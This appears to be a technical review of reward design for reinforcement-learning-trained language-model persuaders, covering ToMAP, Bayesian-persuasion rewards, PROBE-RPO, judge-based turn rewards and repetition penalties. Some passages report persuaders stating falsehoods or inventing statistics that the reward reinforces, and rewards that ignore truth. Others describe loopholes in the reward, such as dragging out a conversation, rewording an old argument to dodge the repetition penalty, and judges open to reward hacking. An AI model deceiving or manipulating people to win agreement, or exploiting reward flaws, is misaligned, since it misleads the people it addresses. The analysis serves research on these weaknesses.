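The total reward for moving from a stance score of a to b and back is positive when the average of a and b is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. For example, moving from 0.25 to 0.50 and back gives a total of -0.17. The total also depends on the number of steps. A single jump from 0.25 to 1 gives a reward of 1, while the same rise in three equal steps gives 0.33 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.83.

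This would matter if an algorithm summed the rewards over a conversation, because the persuader could earn more by letting a mostly convinced persuadee slip back and winning it over again, or by spreading one good argument over several turns. ToMAP scores each argument on its own turn alone, so the persuader gains nothing from a setback that would make a later turn more rewarding. Anyone who reused the formula to optimise whole conversations would face the problem, but could avoid it by rewarding the plain change in agreement instead.

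### Rewards for format and length

Han and colleagues add several smaller rewards, which encourage the persuader to keep its private plan separate from its argument and to keep the argument short:

- The *format reward* is 1 if the output consists of a marked plan followed by a marked argument, and 0 otherwise.
- The *tag reward* gives 0.25 for each of the four markers that open and close these two parts, provided that the marker appears exactly once. A model that forgets one marker still gets partial credit.
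- The *overlength penalty* applies to arguments of more than 200 tokens. It is the excess divided by 200, up to a maximum of 0.5, so an argument of 240 tokens has a penalty of 0.2.

There is also a penalty for repeating earlier arguments, described under "Keeping arguments varied". Han and colleagues multiply each of these terms by 0.1 and add them to the persuasion reward:

total = persuasion + 0.1 × (format + tags + length + repetition)

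where the two penalties count as negative numbers. A correctly formatted argument that changes nothing earns 0.2, and the highest possible total is 1.2.

The length penalty is weak at these weights. It subtracts at most 0.05 from the total, reaching that maximum at 300 tokens. One step up from 0.25 adds 0.167, so a very long argument would offset its penalty if it raised the chance of that step by 30 percentage points. Han and colleagues nevertheless report similar argument lengths across their training runs.

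### Bayesian persuasion

The reward in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has its origin in economics. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) asks how far someone can influence a perfectly rational listener just by choosing what information the listener receives. The interaction has four steps:

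1. The persuader publicly commits to a rule that determines what it will report in each possible state of the world.
2. Chance determines the actual state, and the rule produces a report.
3. The persuadee, who knows the rule, updates its belief using Bayes' rule.
4. The persuadee takes the action that is best for itself given this belief, and both sides receive their payoffs.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least 50% probable. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. She chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but she must report the result truthfully.

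The judge acquits everyone if the prosecutor doesn't investigate, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if she orders a perfect test. She gets more convictions with an imperfect test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get a "guilty" result. The judge knows that half of these 60 are innocent, but he convicts them all because a 50% probability of guilt is just enough. The prosecutor doesn't lie, and the judge understands what she is doing, yet she gets twice as many convictions as with a perfect test.

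The prosecutor cannot raise the judge's belief in guilt on average, a constraint called *Bayes plausibility*. The judge ends with a belief of 50% in 60 cases and 0% in the other 40, so the average is still 30%. The prosecutor gains because the verdict is all or nothing, so a belief of 50% is as useful to her as certainty. If her payoff rose in proportion to the judge's belief, no test could raise her average payoff.

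The general solution can be found from a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is 0 below a belief of 50% and 1 from there upwards. By mixing two beliefs, the prosecutor can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the graph. The best line runs from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at a belief of 50%, which gives an expected payoff of 0.6 at the starting belief of 30%. Economists call the curve formed by the best such lines the *concave closure* of the payoff.

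The conviction rate also depends on the judge's starting belief. If 10% of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor's best test would lead to a conviction rate of 20%, and if 45% were guilty, the rate would be 90%. If 60% were guilty, the judge would convict everyone without a test, so the prosecutor would gain nothing from one.

### From the courtroom to a reward

Cheng and You have the persuadee choose one of seven positions on a claim, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", scored from 1 to 7. The persuader's payoff is that score. The reward is

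r = v(a) − v̂(μ₀)

where a is the position that the persuadee chooses after the message, v(a) is its score, and v̂(μ₀) is the score to expect from the persuadee's initial belief, μ₀. If the persuadee would have chosen 4 and now chooses 5, the reward is 1.

The printed formula mistakenly defines the baseline, v̂(μ₀), as the highest expected score over all the positions the persuadee could choose. That baseline would always be 7, so no reward could be positive. Cheng and You also describe the baseline as the persuader's payoff when the persuadee makes its own best choice, which fits their statement that successful persuasion earns a positive reward. The difference should matter little in training, because subtracting the same number from every attempt leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, and PPO's critic can learn to allow for a constant.

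Unlike ToMAP's formula, this one rewards a rise from 2 to 3 as much as a rise from 6 to 7. It also rewards the persuader when the persuadee simply becomes more agreeable, because the persuadee rates only the claim and not its opposite.

For conversations of several rounds, Cheng and You draw on a model by the economist Jeffrey Ely (2017), in which the state of the world can change at an unpredictable moment. The persuadee does what the persuader wants until it thinks the change has probably happened. The persuader does best by staying silent until the persuadee is about to reach that point, and then releasing information a little at a time. Most of the claims in Cheng and You's data, such as the claim that seatbelt laws exist mainly to raise money from fines, involve no such change. The persuader's prompt describes information "evolving over time", but only what the two models have said changes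 during the conversation.

### What the training achieved

Cheng and You trained Llama 3.2-3B to persuade Llama 3.1-8B, using about 2,700 claims from four collections, including ChangeMyView and the debating site debate.org. By their description, each training episode ended after one message and one reply, so they too rewarded single turns. They then tested the persuader in conversations of one and three rounds.

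| Persuader | Average gain after one round | Average gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, untrained | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, trained with PPO | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, trained with GRPO | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, untrained | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, untrained for this task | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained for this task | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Training raised the three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. The improvement appeared in all four collections and with both algorithms, which makes it unlikely to be an accident of one run. It is still small. An extra 0.17 points is less than 3% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other, and the trained model remained slightly less persuasive than an untrained model from the same family with eight billion parameters. (Results against other persuadees appear under "How trained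 persuaders do against other models and people".)

The one-round results, for which Cheng and You give no margins of error, hardly changed. This may be partly because the persuadee's stance barely shifted after one message from any of the persuaders. It shifted much more than three times as far after three rounds. The persuadee ends each turn with a question, and people who read its conversations with DeepSeek-R1 noticed that it often asked for more information before committing to a position. A persuader with only one message cannot answer these questions.

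Those readers were 45 online participants whom Cheng and You recruited to check whether the persuadee reacted sensibly. They judged that its opinion had moved in a reasonable direction in 77% of cases after the first turn and 85% after the third. They also rated how reasonable the size of the change was, giving it about 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant "very reasonable". These results give some support to using the model as a stand-in for a rational listener, but Cheng and You tested the direction judgments only against 50% and the size ratings only against the midpoint of the scale. A persuadee could pass both tests and still often misjudge an argument.

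Cheng and You also checked whether the gains depended on the persuadee's starting belief, which they estimated from the probability that the persuadee model gave to the word "yes" when it saw the claim. They found larger gains when this probability was medium to high. They consider this close to the theory's prediction, but the match is only partial, because the theory also predicts small gains when the persuadee is already strongly in favour.

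### Whether this setting excludes deception

Cheng and You state that models can influence people by revealing information strategically "without resorting to deception", and that their framework focuses on truthful persuasion that improves welfare. The first claim is correct in the theory, because the prosecutor must follow the rule she announced and the judge knows that rule, so her reports cannot mislead him.

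In this theory, however, persuasion does not necessarily improve welfare. If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge acquits everyone and is right about the 70 innocent defendants. After her carefully chosen test, he convicts the 30 guilty defendants but also 30 innocent ones, and acquits the other 40, so he is still right in 70 cases.

The training setup lacks the features that rule out lying in the theory. The persuader does not announce a rule, and nothing would make it follow one. It has no private evidence to reveal or withhold. Cheng and You tell the persuader in its prompt that it knows the true state of the world, but they use the claim itself as that state, and the persuader must defend the claim whether or not it is true.

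A true argument and a false one also earn the persuader the same reward if they lead to the same answer. The reward is a score attached to the persuadee's answer, and Cheng and You define this score as independent of the state of the world. The only safeguard would be a persuadee that noticed when an argument was false, and its instructions make that less likely. It is told that the persuader is trying to influence it, but also that the persuader "still uses the information objectively".

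One of Cheng and You's examples shows the problem. The persuadee began neutral on the claim that ice melts into water when sufficiently heated. The untrained persuader gave a short and broadly correct explanation, and the persuadee did not change its stance. The version trained with PPO wrote a longer answer, with the correct melting point and some detail about salt and pressure, but it also falsely stated that the melting point gradually increases as the ice gets hotter. The persuadee moved towards supporting the claim. The extra detail may well have persuaded it, and the false sentence may have contributed nothing, but the reward would reinforce the whole answer.

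The persuadee's questions add to the pressure. In another conversation, about whether society stigmatises physical violence too heavily compared with other harms, the persuadee asked DeepSeek-R1 for specific data. DeepSeek-R1 gave precise statistics on sentencing and suicide risk, and the persuadee called the sentencing figures "particularly striking". Neither model could look anything up. A persuader in this position can decline to give figures, recall them correctly or make them up, and the reward is highest for whichever answer moves the persuadee furthest.

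Bayes plausibility gives another check on how closely the experiments match the theory. Suppose the persuadee's rating is its belief, placed on the seven-point scale and rounded to the nearest whole number. If the persuadee were a Bayesian who knew the persuader's policy, the persuader could gain only from the rounding, by raising beliefs just to the next threshold, and its average gain would be less than one point. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 1.27 exceeds that limit. The ratings may not follow beliefs this closely, or the persuadee may have started out too sceptical of true claims. If neither is the case, the persuadee trusted DeepSeek-R1 more than such a Bayesian would have. The trained model's gain of 0.38 is within the limit, so this check does not show whether the persuadee trusted it too much.

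ToMAP has the same gap, although Han and colleagues do not present it as a model of truthful persuasion. They prompt the persuader not to include unverified information, but no reward depends on whether it complies. The formula is also symmetrical, so a persuader would receive the same persuasion reward for moving the same persuadee equally far towards the opposite claim from the same starting agreement.

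He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to bring the missing commitment into ordinary conversation. Their persuader describes its own honesty as part of its message. A car seller might say that when a car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80% chance that the seller is lying about it. The buyer can then work out how much to believe. If 40% of the cars are good and the seller always calls a good car good, the probability that a car described as good really is good is

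0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.45

If the seller instead admits to lying about only 20% of bad cars, the probability rises to 0.77. But the buyer cannot check this figure. A seller who claims 20% but lies about every bad car leaves the buyer with a belief of 77% when the correct one is 40%. In the theory, the persuader's rule constrains what it can report, whereas here the rule is another statement that may be false. He et al. describe the method as a rhetorical tactic.

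The new method seems to persuade language models. When its persuader received the relevant probabilities and payoffs, an average of 77% to 82% of attempts succeeded, depending on whether it showed its calculations. Persuaders that used other approaches succeeded in 59% to 60% of attempts, but they did not receive those numbers, so the comparison favours the new method. When no persuader received them, the new method succeeded in 82% to 92% of attempts and the other approaches in 79% to 80%.

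## Rewarding progress during a conversation

ToMAP and Cheng and You's method reward each message separately, which gives a persuader no direct incentive to plan ahead. A single reward for how the conversation ends would provide that incentive, but it would not show which messages contributed to the outcome. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*.

### Why a final decision teaches so little

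Standard GRPO assigns the same advantage to everything the persuader wrote in a conversation. Training still gradually favours good arguments over bad ones, because good ones appear more often in successful conversations, but this takes a lot of data.

*MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support conversations, explains why the attempts are difficult to compare turn by turn. They diverge after the first message, so the third message in one attempt answers a different conversation from the third message in another. A fair comparison would need several alternative messages at every point the conversation could reach. With four alternatives at each of six turns, this would take 4⁶ = 4,096 conversations for a single scenario.

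GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward, and such groups are also common when success is rare. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and only success earns a reward, all four attempts in a group will fail 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

The DAPO algorithm replaces groups whose attempts all earn the same reward by sampling new attempts until the rewards differ. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) compares DAPO with GRPO on a model that learned to rate image quality. Under GRPO, 15.75% of groups had identical rewards. DAPO eliminated these groups, but it needed 1.87 times as many attempts and lengthened training by about 40%.

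### How PROBE-RPO measures progress

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* introduces PROBE-RPO, a method that obtains a reward from the persuadee after every turn. The researchers used it to train Qwen3-4B as a persuader in PersuArena, the simulation environment with hidden profiles. The persuadee was the larger Qwen3-14B, whose parameters stayed fixed. Each turn has four steps:

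1. The persuader writes a message, and the persuadee replies in character.
2. The software makes temporary copies of the persuadee's context, which contains its hidden profile and the conversation so far.
3. It adds a different yes/no question to each of three copies and reads how probable the persuadee model considers "Yes" and "No" as the next word.
4. It discards the copies, so the questions have no effect on the rest of the conversation.

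The questions ask whether the persuader has understood what worries the persuadee, whether the persuader is being persuasive, and whether the persuadee is more open to the proposal than before. The score for each question is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", which lies between −1 and 1. The belief score, B, is the average of the three. The process reward for turn t is half the change in that score:

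rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

Rewarding the change means that a persuader gets no credit for a persuadee that was receptive from the start.

In one test scenario, a lab manager tries to persuade the head of the laboratory to register the plan for a study publicly and repeat the result internally before submitting an important paper. The head of the laboratory resists any kind of pressure, however good the argument. The persuader succeeded in five turns:

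| Turn | Persuader's move | Understands worries | Persuasive | More open | Belief score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what is behind the concern | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Presents the plan as a matter of credibility, not bureaucracy | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.98 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Proposes a specific 30-day procedure | 0.99 | −0.64 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.716 |
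| 4 | Hands the decision back | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.242 |
| 5 | Calls the plan a shared choice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.032 |

At turn 3, the belief score is (0.99 − 0.64 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.45. It was −0.98 a turn earlier, so the reward is (0.45 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.715, or 0.716 with unrounded scores.

The five rewards add up to 1, which is half the total rise from −1 to 1. The same holds for a conversation of any length, T, because the intermediate scores cancel:

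r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = (B_T − B₀) / 2

A persuader therefore cannot increase this total by dragging out the conversation, or by letting the persuadee's belief fall and then raising it again. If an algorithm added up ToMAP's rewards, the total would not have this property.

The persuader's credit for a turn also includes the process rewards for later turns. PROBE-RPO first multiplies each process reward by a weight, normally 0.5, and subtracts the average for all turns in the group. It then adds up the results from the current turn to the last. If the group's average were 0.1 in the example, the five turns would get credits of 0, 0.10, 0.20, −0.06 and −0.08. The 30-day proposal would get the most, and the message before it would get some credit in case it helped. The last two turns would get slightly negative credit because little progress was left to make, even though they led to the acceptance.

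### How informative the questions are

The total process reward is a fairly good indicator of success. When one conversation ended in full acceptance and another did not, the first had the higher total 88% of the time.

The measure is coarse within a conversation. About 83% of the individual scores were above 0.95 or below −0.95, so most of the reward comes in a few sudden jumps. The openness question adds to the coarseness because it is already about a change, and the reward measures the change in the answer. A persuadee that became a little more open at every turn could answer "Yes" each time, but the persuader would be rewarded only when the answer first became "Yes".

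The three scores are also strongly correlated (0.85 to 0.95). Their turn-by-turn changes are less correlated (0.14 to 0.56), so asking three questions provides some extra information.

A more serious weakness is that "Yes" favours the persuader on all three questions. Han and colleagues limited the effect of general agreeableness by asking about a claim and its opposite, but PROBE-RPO has no such check. The researchers describe how to include a question on which "Yes" would count against the persuader, such as one about felt pressure, but did not use one. (That option comes up again under "Reducing manipulative argument".)

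### Adding a reward for the decision

A persuader can earn nearly all of the process rewards by making the persuadee receptive, so it has little reason to ask for a decision. PROBE-RPO therefore adds a reward based on how the conversation ends: +3 for acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 if the decision is still pending and −3 for rejection.

Another copy of Qwen3-14B also judges the finished conversation, rating the persuader's strategy from 1 to 5. The rating is based on whether the persuader asked about concerns before arguing, adapted to the persuadee's resistance, and changed approach after an objection. The prompt's criteria do not include whether the persuader succeeded. Subtracting 3 from the rating gives a strategy score between −2 and +2. If the judge had given the laboratory conversation a 4, the final reward would have been 3 + 1 = 4, and the weighted process rewards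 would have added 0.5.

The judge's three criteria closely match the advice in the persuader's own prompt, so the strategy score partly rewards the persuader for following instructions.

### Results on new scenarios

The researchers tested PROBE-RPO on 120 scenarios not used in training. They compared it with versions that lacked some of the rewards and with models not trained for this task. Each model argued with Qwen3-14B for up to ten turns.

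| Persuader | Accepted | Conditionally accepted | Pending | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE-RPO | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Decision reward and strategy score only | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Decision reward only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Process rewards only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no training for this task | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
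| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best of the five models without special training. PROBE-RPO won full acceptance in 40 scenarios where Claude did not, and Claude did so in 8 where PROBE-RPO did not. PROBE-RPO's conversations averaged 5.7 turns, compared with 8.1 for the untrained Qwen3-4B.

The version with only process rewards shows why the final reward matters. It often won conditional acceptance but seldom full acceptance.

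PROBE-RPO had 11 rejections, while the untrained model and the best version without process rewards had 5 each. Its advantage came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. Compared with the untrained model, the most common change in outcome was from pending to accepted, which happened in 40 scenarios.

The final reward may encourage this pattern. Suppose a persuader can either let a conversation end as pending, for a reward of −1, or press for a decision that will bring +3 or −3. Pressing has the higher expected reward if the chance of acceptance is above one in three. In practice the threshold may be lower, because a conversation continues after a first rejection.

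PROBE-RPO gained acceptance in 63 scenarios, compared with 43 for the best version without process rewards. Chance variation in the test conversations would not usually produce a gap this large, but each version was trained only once. The comparison may also understate what the final reward can achieve alone, because the acceptance rate of the version without process rewards rose from 21.7% after 60 training steps to 35.8% after 80, and the researchers did not test it later.

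### Why a moderate weight works best

The weight on the process rewards makes a large difference. The researchers trained with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, keeping the final reward the same. The last two columns below describe each run at its best-performing point. "Receptive" persuadees are those whose belief score ended above 0.5.

| Weight | Accepted after 60 steps | Accepted at best | Average final belief score | Receptive persuadees who accepted |
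|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% | 35.8% | 0.56 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0.67 | 67.0% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 30.0% | 0.67 | 38.5% |

With a weight of 0, the persuader learned nothing from 21% of groups, because all four attempts earned the same final reward. This share grew to about 35% late in training. With a weight of 0.5, only 10.3% of groups had identical final rewards, and in 83% of those, the process rewards still differed between attempts. More precise credit for individual turns probably helped too, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

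When the process rewards had a weight of 1, the persuader made persuadees just as receptive as with a weight of 0.5 but won far fewer acceptances. The process rewards are almost the same whether a persuadee is nearly convinced or commits. In the run with a weight of 0.5, the weighted process rewards for a conversation could total at most 0.5, and they averaged 0.479 for accepted conversations and 0.461 for conditionally accepted ones. The decision reward differs by 2 points between these two outcomes.

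Claude Haiku 4.5's attempt at the laboratory scenario shows how a persuader can earn high process rewards without succeeding. The persuadee's belief score had reached its maximum by turn 6, but the head of the laboratory spent the remaining turns promising to review the plan, and the conversation ended as pending.

Final rewards can reach 5 points, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation within the group, which usually shrinks them. PROBE-RPO does not rescale the process rewards, so they made up about 27% of the training signal at a weight of 1 and about 16% at a weight of 0.5.

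The researchers also labelled 5,108 of the persuaders' messages to see which moves were linked to acceptance and which to high process rewards. Spelling out who would do what, and when, raised the chance of acceptance by 16.4 percentage points but received the lowest process rewards. Open questions about the persuadee's concerns received the highest process rewards but had no clear link to acceptance. A persuader trained mainly on process rewards would therefore learn to keep asking questions when it should be settling the details.

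Performance during training was a poor guide to the right weight. The run with a weight of 1 had the highest acceptance rate in training, but between steps 60 and 80 its acceptance rate on the test scenarios fell from 25.0% to 17.5% while its training rate kept rising.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside persuasion. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, they trained models to play Twenty Questions, rewarding each question that raised the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A weight of 0.1 on this reward worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 or more. The reward has no upper limit, so these weights are not comparable with PROBE-RPO's. Training was also more stable when they ignored falls in probability. In persuasion, ignoring falls would let a persuader earn extra reward by losing ground and regaining it.

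Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible way to limit the side effects of process rewards in *EIBench*. They trained a model to handle emotional conversations, such as comforting someone or repairing trust after a mistake. After each reply, a simulated user updated a score for negative emotion and another for the relationship, and the changes served as process rewards. The trained model scored +22.4, compared with −4.9 when training used only the final result. Here too, an intermediate weight worked best.

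Zhu and colleagues subtracted each conversation's average process reward from the reward for each turn. The process rewards then only shift credit between turns, and the final reward alone determines which conversations are favoured. Without the subtraction, the score was only +10.0. PROBE-RPO subtracts a group average instead, so it still favours conversations that end with a higher belief score. Subtracting each conversation's average might allow PROBE-RPO to use a larger weight safely, although Zhu and colleagues' task, emotional support, is an easier case because its final score uses the same two measures as the process rewards.

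### Asking a judge to score each turn

Another way to assign credit is to have a separate model judge every message. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) did this for role-played social tasks, such as persuading a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping trip. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and scored how much each message had contributed to the speaker's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward was that contribution multiplied by the score for the whole conversation, so a message with a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 out of 10 would earn 4. GPT-4o also scored the effect on the relationship and the knowledge gained, and the final version of the reward averaged all three.

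Rewards for individual messages worked better when the judge, GPT-4o, saw the whole conversation before assigning them. On the hardest tasks, a model trained this way averaged 7.81 out of 10 for achieving its goal. The average was 6.69 when GPT-4o saw only the conversation up to each message, which was slightly below the 6.76 of a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. Dividing the credit equally between messages gave a lower average of 5.61.

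Calling a large judge throughout training would be slow and expensive, so Yu and colleagues trained a second model, with seven billion parameters, to predict GPT-4o's scores from the conversation so far. Training this predictor took about five hours on four graphics cards, compared with 24 hours on eight for the reinforcement learning. The predictor still had to run alongside the persuader.

PROBE-RPO scores its turns without an extra model, but its three questions took 0.311 seconds per turn, no faster than the 0.306 seconds taken by a judge the same size as the persuadee. PROBE-RPO also uses a judge for the strategy score, which occupied its own graphics card during training, so the full method does not achieve the full hardware saving.

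Judges may also have biases that the trained model learns to satisfy. When Yu and colleagues added the relationship and knowledge scores to the reward, GPT-4o's rating of goal achievement rose from 7.21 to 7.81, but human ratings rose only from 5.80 to 5.89. The average message also grew from 52 to 77 words, and GPT-4o may have favoured the longer messages. Yu and colleagues argue that the improvement was not due to reward hacking, since it held with five different models as evaluators, but those models could share a bias. The human ratings covered just 28 conversations per method, too few to determine whether reward hacking occurred.

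Such a judge also does not necessarily discourage deception. GPT-4o had instructions to score how important a message was to the goal and to ignore its quality, so a misleading claim that secured agreement could score highly. None of PROBE-RPO's three questions is about truth either.

Taking the reward from the persuadee does not remove bias. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each scored higher when the same model also played the simulated user. Qwen3-Max scored 20.6 with itself as the user and 14.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 23.3 with itself and 14.4 with Qwen3-Max. PROBE-RPO's persuader, persuadee and judge all come from the Qwen3 family, so a similar bias could affect its rewards.

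The PROBE-RPO paper does not test a version that replaces the three questions with a judge's score for each turn, so it is unclear which gives the better reward for persuasion. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison in mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation. It divides the final reward between turns using either a judge, Qwen2.5-14B, or a model that learned from the outcomes of the conversations during training. Across the three tasks and two training algorithms, the judge improved on an undivided final reward in four of six cases, usually by a small amount. The best-performing form of the learned rewards improved on the undivided reward in all six.

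A stronger judge might have done better. Human experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro's picks matched 58 of their 64 choices, compared with 48 for the learned rewards. But running a model of that size on every turn of every training conversation would be expensive.

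## Keeping arguments varied

Most of the rewards described so far do not depend on whether an argument is new. A persuader that finds one effective line of argument therefore has an incentive to reuse it in its next message and its next conversation.

### Why training narrows what a persuader says

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training language models to give varied responses, attributes the loss of variety to the training objective. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which is highest when the model always gives the response with the highest reward. Suppose an argument about lost jobs gets an average reward of 0.33 and one about higher prices gets 0.30. Both are good, but every use of the second lowers the overall average, so training gradually removes it, which researchers call *mode collapse*.

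The KL penalty, which is partly meant to preserve variety, does little to prevent collapse because it grows only mildly when the trained model stops writing text that the original favoured. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this form of KL divergence as a reason methods such as GRPO are prone to collapse. Suppose the original model chose equally often between four arguments, and the trained model uses only one. The divergence is then log 4, or about 1.39. With ToMAP's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty for abandoning the other three arguments is about 0.0014, while raising agreement by a single step adds at least 0.125 to the reward.

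Another common remedy is a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −E[log π(y|x)]

Entropy is zero for a model that always writes the same text and log 4 for one that chooses among four texts with equal probability. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) both cite earlier findings that an entropy bonus is not enough to prevent collapse. For a persuader, the bonus also fails to separate varied wording from varied arguments, because ten paraphrases of one argument can have as much entropy as ten different arguments.

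Collapse is easy to miss during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on measurement failures in AI, points out that each output of a collapsed model still scores well and that the average reward keeps rising. The loss of variety shows only when someone compares many outputs.

### Wording, content and tactic

A persuader can vary its arguments in three ways, and variety of one kind does not guarantee the others. It varies the *wording* when it replaces "firms will lay off workers" with "staff will lose their jobs". It varies the *content* when it gives a different reason, such as higher prices. It varies the *tactic* when it persuades in a different way, for example by granting that large chains can afford the increase before turning to corner shops.

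The choice of texts to compare also matters. Work on mode collapse usually compares many responses to the same prompt, whereas Han and colleagues compare successive messages in one conversation. A persuader could never repeat itself within a conversation and still have collapsed completely, because it uses the same three arguments in the same order every time.

### ToMAP's repetition penalty

Han and colleagues penalise repeated wording. They take every sequence of eight consecutive tokens in a new argument and calculate the share, τ, that the persuader has already used in earlier turns. The penalty is

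r = min(0, 0.1 − τ)

so overlap of up to 10% costs nothing. An argument with 12% overlap has a penalty of 0.02, which the weight of 0.1 on the smaller rewards reduces to 0.002, against a main reward between −1 and 1.

An argument of the maximum length, 200 tokens, contains 193 overlapping eight-token sequences. Copying one 30-token sentence from an earlier turn repeats 23 of them, or 12%. If the persuadee's agreement is 0.25, the copied sentence offsets its penalty by raising the chance of a one-step gain by little more than one percentage point. Even repeating a whole argument word for word lowers the reward by only 0.09.

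The penalty still has some influence. Agreement changes in steps of 0.125, so many arguments produce no measured change and earn a main reward of exactly 0. Between two such arguments, training favours the one that scores better on the smaller terms, which include the penalty.

But the penalty covers only wording, so a persuader could avoid it entirely by changing every eighth token of an old argument. Something similar happened, presumably unintentionally, in the minimum-wage conversation that lowered Llama 3.1's agreement. In the shortened version that Han and colleagues print, the persuader ends by blaming inflation and market pressures and predicting layoffs or closures. It had already mentioned layoffs and closures in its first message and inflation in its second. The persuader had run out of new things to say, but the penalty would be zero because no sequence of eight words appears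 twice.

### Where the variety came from

Han and colleagues tracked repetition while training three versions of their persuader. One used plain reinforcement learning. Another also had three counterclaims in its prompt, which are statements the persuadee might hold against the claim. The full ToMAP persuader had the counterclaims and an estimate of how far the persuadee agreed with each. (The section "Modelling what the opponent believes" explains how the system produces them.)

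The plain version grew more repetitive late in training despite the penalty, and its overlap between consecutive turns reached 12%. The two versions with counterclaims stayed varied throughout. All three wrote arguments of similar length, so length does not explain the difference.

The penalty does not explain the variety either, since it applied to the plain version too. The prompt is the more likely source. A plain persuader sees only the claim and the conversation, so the argument that seemed best in the first turn may well still seem best in the third. A persuader given three counterclaims can answer a different one in each of its three turns. This suggests that giving a persuader something new to talk about works better than a small penalty for repetition. A much larger penalty might also have worked, but it could have taught the persuader to reword the same argument.

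The extra variety did not make the persuader more persuasive by itself. In an earlier version of the paper, the persuader that had only counterclaims shifted the training persuadee's agreement by an average of 11.9 points over three turns, compared with 12.0 for plain reinforcement learning. Full ToMAP, which also had information about which objections mattered to its opponent, achieved 19.2.

### Conversations of ten turns

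Repetition should do more harm in a longer conversation, because the persuader has more time to run out of new arguments. Han and colleagues therefore let the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B, the persuadee used in training, take ten turns each instead of three.

Plain reinforcement learning was ahead of the untrained model for the first three turns. After that its agreement shift levelled off and even declined, while ToMAP kept gaining. In the earlier version of the paper, ToMAP led plain reinforcement learning by 10.64 points after ten turns and the untrained model by 11.86, so plain reinforcement learning was only 1.22 points better than no training.

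Training used three-turn conversations, so the later turns were unfamiliar to every trained persuader. Plain training seems to have taught the persuader to open strongly but not much more. A natural explanation for the plateau is that it ran out of arguments, but the test does not isolate this cause, because ToMAP also received a fresh estimate of the persuadee's attitudes at every turn. A ten-turn test of the version with only counterclaims would help separate the two effects. Some prompted persuadees also shift more in response to bare repetition than to real arguments, and the plain persuader might have kept gaining against one of those.

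### Which tactics ToMAP uses

To compare tactics, Han and colleagues had GPT-4o label arguments by the untrained model and by ToMAP, choosing one or more of nine tactics for each. ToMAP more often used three that respond to the listener:

- *Common ground* starts from values or premises that both sides share.
- *Gradual concession* gets the persuadee to accept a mild point before moving on to a more controversial one.
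- *Preemptive rebuttal* answers an objection before the persuadee raises it.

ToMAP used less rhetoric, such as metaphors and rhetorical questions, and fewer social appeals, such as claims that everyone agrees. It appealed slightly more often to evidence and less often to authority. Han and colleagues conclude that its style is more logical and more aware of the opponent.

These counts have several weaknesses. GPT-4o did the labelling, and its instructions included the persuader's private plan as well as the argument. ToMAP's plans grew longer during training, which gave GPT-4o more text to find tactics in, and it may have counted some that the persuadee never saw. The counts also compare ToMAP with the untrained model, not with plain reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning rather than the counterclaims may have changed the tactics.

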